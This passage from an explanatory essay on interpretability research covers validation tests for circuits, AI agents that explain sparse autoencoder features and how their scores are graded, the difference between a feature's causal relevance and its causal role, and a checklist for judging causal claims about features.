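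A poor circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests. A circuit passes them when the researchers fail to find a difference or a relationship, which is more likely if they use few inputs. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often poor circuits pass for this reason.

### Agents that test explanations

A feature's name is a claim too, and people can't check thousands of names by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent called DAFI to do this for sparse autoencoder features. It explains what activates a feature, what strengthening the feature does to the output, and how the two are related. It works in up to ten rounds:

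1. Propose an explanation.
2. Write prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that shouldn't, and run them.
3. Change the feature's value during a run and record which tokens become more or less likely.
4. Revise whichever parts of the explanation did badly.

On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 91.4% for explaining what activates a feature, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. This score combines accuracy on the two kinds of prompt in step 2. The agent scored 66.7% for explaining effects on the output, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method. A score of 100% would mean the explanation covered everything the feature promoted and nothing it suppressed. Once the agent could reuse lessons from earlier features, its explanations passed all three tests for 92% of new features, up from 58%.

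These figures are probably too high, because the agent revises its explanations using the same tests that determine its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the language model that runs the agent, also does most of the grading. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations instead, it agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80% of those about how input and output are related. Two human researchers checked the decisions about how input and output are related for 40 features, and agreed in 95% and 92.5% of cases.

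Among features that the agent could explain reliably at both the input and the output, 70.7% had different meanings in the two places. For instance, a feature might be active on "cat" and "kitten" but make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The name "praise words" may therefore be a poor guide to what A does.

Another agent can report that no single explanation of a feature is best. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. A revised explanation beat the first attempt for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model running the agent. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" did about as well as "terms related to medical research and methodologies", so the agent flagged the feature as having more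 than one meaning.

### Causal relevance and causal role

An ablation can show that feature A matters (its causal relevance) without showing what it does (its causal role). Hu and colleagues illustrate this distinction with research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song immediately impaired the birds' singing, but birds recovered after researchers permanently destroyed the region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions, so its effect wasn't a reliable guide to what the silenced region did.

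Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation a component performs and work out what else should happen if they are right. In our example, removing A while the model processes an enthusiastic review lowers the score for "positive". At least three accounts of A's role would explain this result. To tell them apart, the investigator can strengthen A while the model processes a mildly unfavourable review, first with the usual instructions and then with instructions to swap the labels, so that "negative" means favourable.

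| What A might do | Usual labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Represent that the review is favourable | Towards "positive" | Towards "negative" |
| Promote the word "positive" | Towards "positive" | Towards "positive" |
| Represent how strongly the reviewer feels | Towards "negative" | Towards "positive" |

Each account predicts a different pair of results, so these two experiments can distinguish the accounts if the model follows the swapped instructions. Repeating the original ablation on thousands more enthusiastic reviews would not distinguish them.

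### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers think that usefulness matters more than finding a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by its results on measurable tasks, chosen to help with some larger goal. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly treats the field's methods as engineering tools for making models safer, more capable and more efficient.

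*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Research can also produce useful results without finding a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a neural network.

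But they object to relying on an imperfect list of features because success may not carry over to new inputs, and that objection applies here too. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed on new kinds of data, and model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt. Success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere.

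How much it matters which explanation is right depends on what the explanation is for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only a group of related concepts, while editing a model's knowledge requires identifying individual ones. A shop that uses A to sort film reviews can test A on film reviews and keep checking that it works, without knowing which of several explanations is right. Anyone who wants to rely on A in untested situations does need to know, at least where the explanations predict different results, and those are the cases to test first.

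### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a claim

Often the right response to "F causes P" is to accept a weaker version of it. These questions help to find that version:

1. How did the investigator measure P, and on which model and inputs? Limit the claim to those.
2. Did the investigator change F or only record it? If they only recorded it, accept that F predicts P and nothing more.
3. Is the claim about an average or one particular run? For one run, ask for a rerun of that input and a statement of what stayed fixed.
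4. Does the effect persist with new inputs, reworded prompts and a different replacement value?
5. Is the effect clearly larger than that of random features, and would the same procedure find an equally convincing feature in a random network?
6. How much did the result vary when the investigator resampled the data or changed the settings?
7. Which other explanations fit the same results? Unless the investigator has ruled them out, change "the cause" to "a cause".
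8. Has anyone tested what F does, as well as whether it matters? If not, treat its name as a guess.
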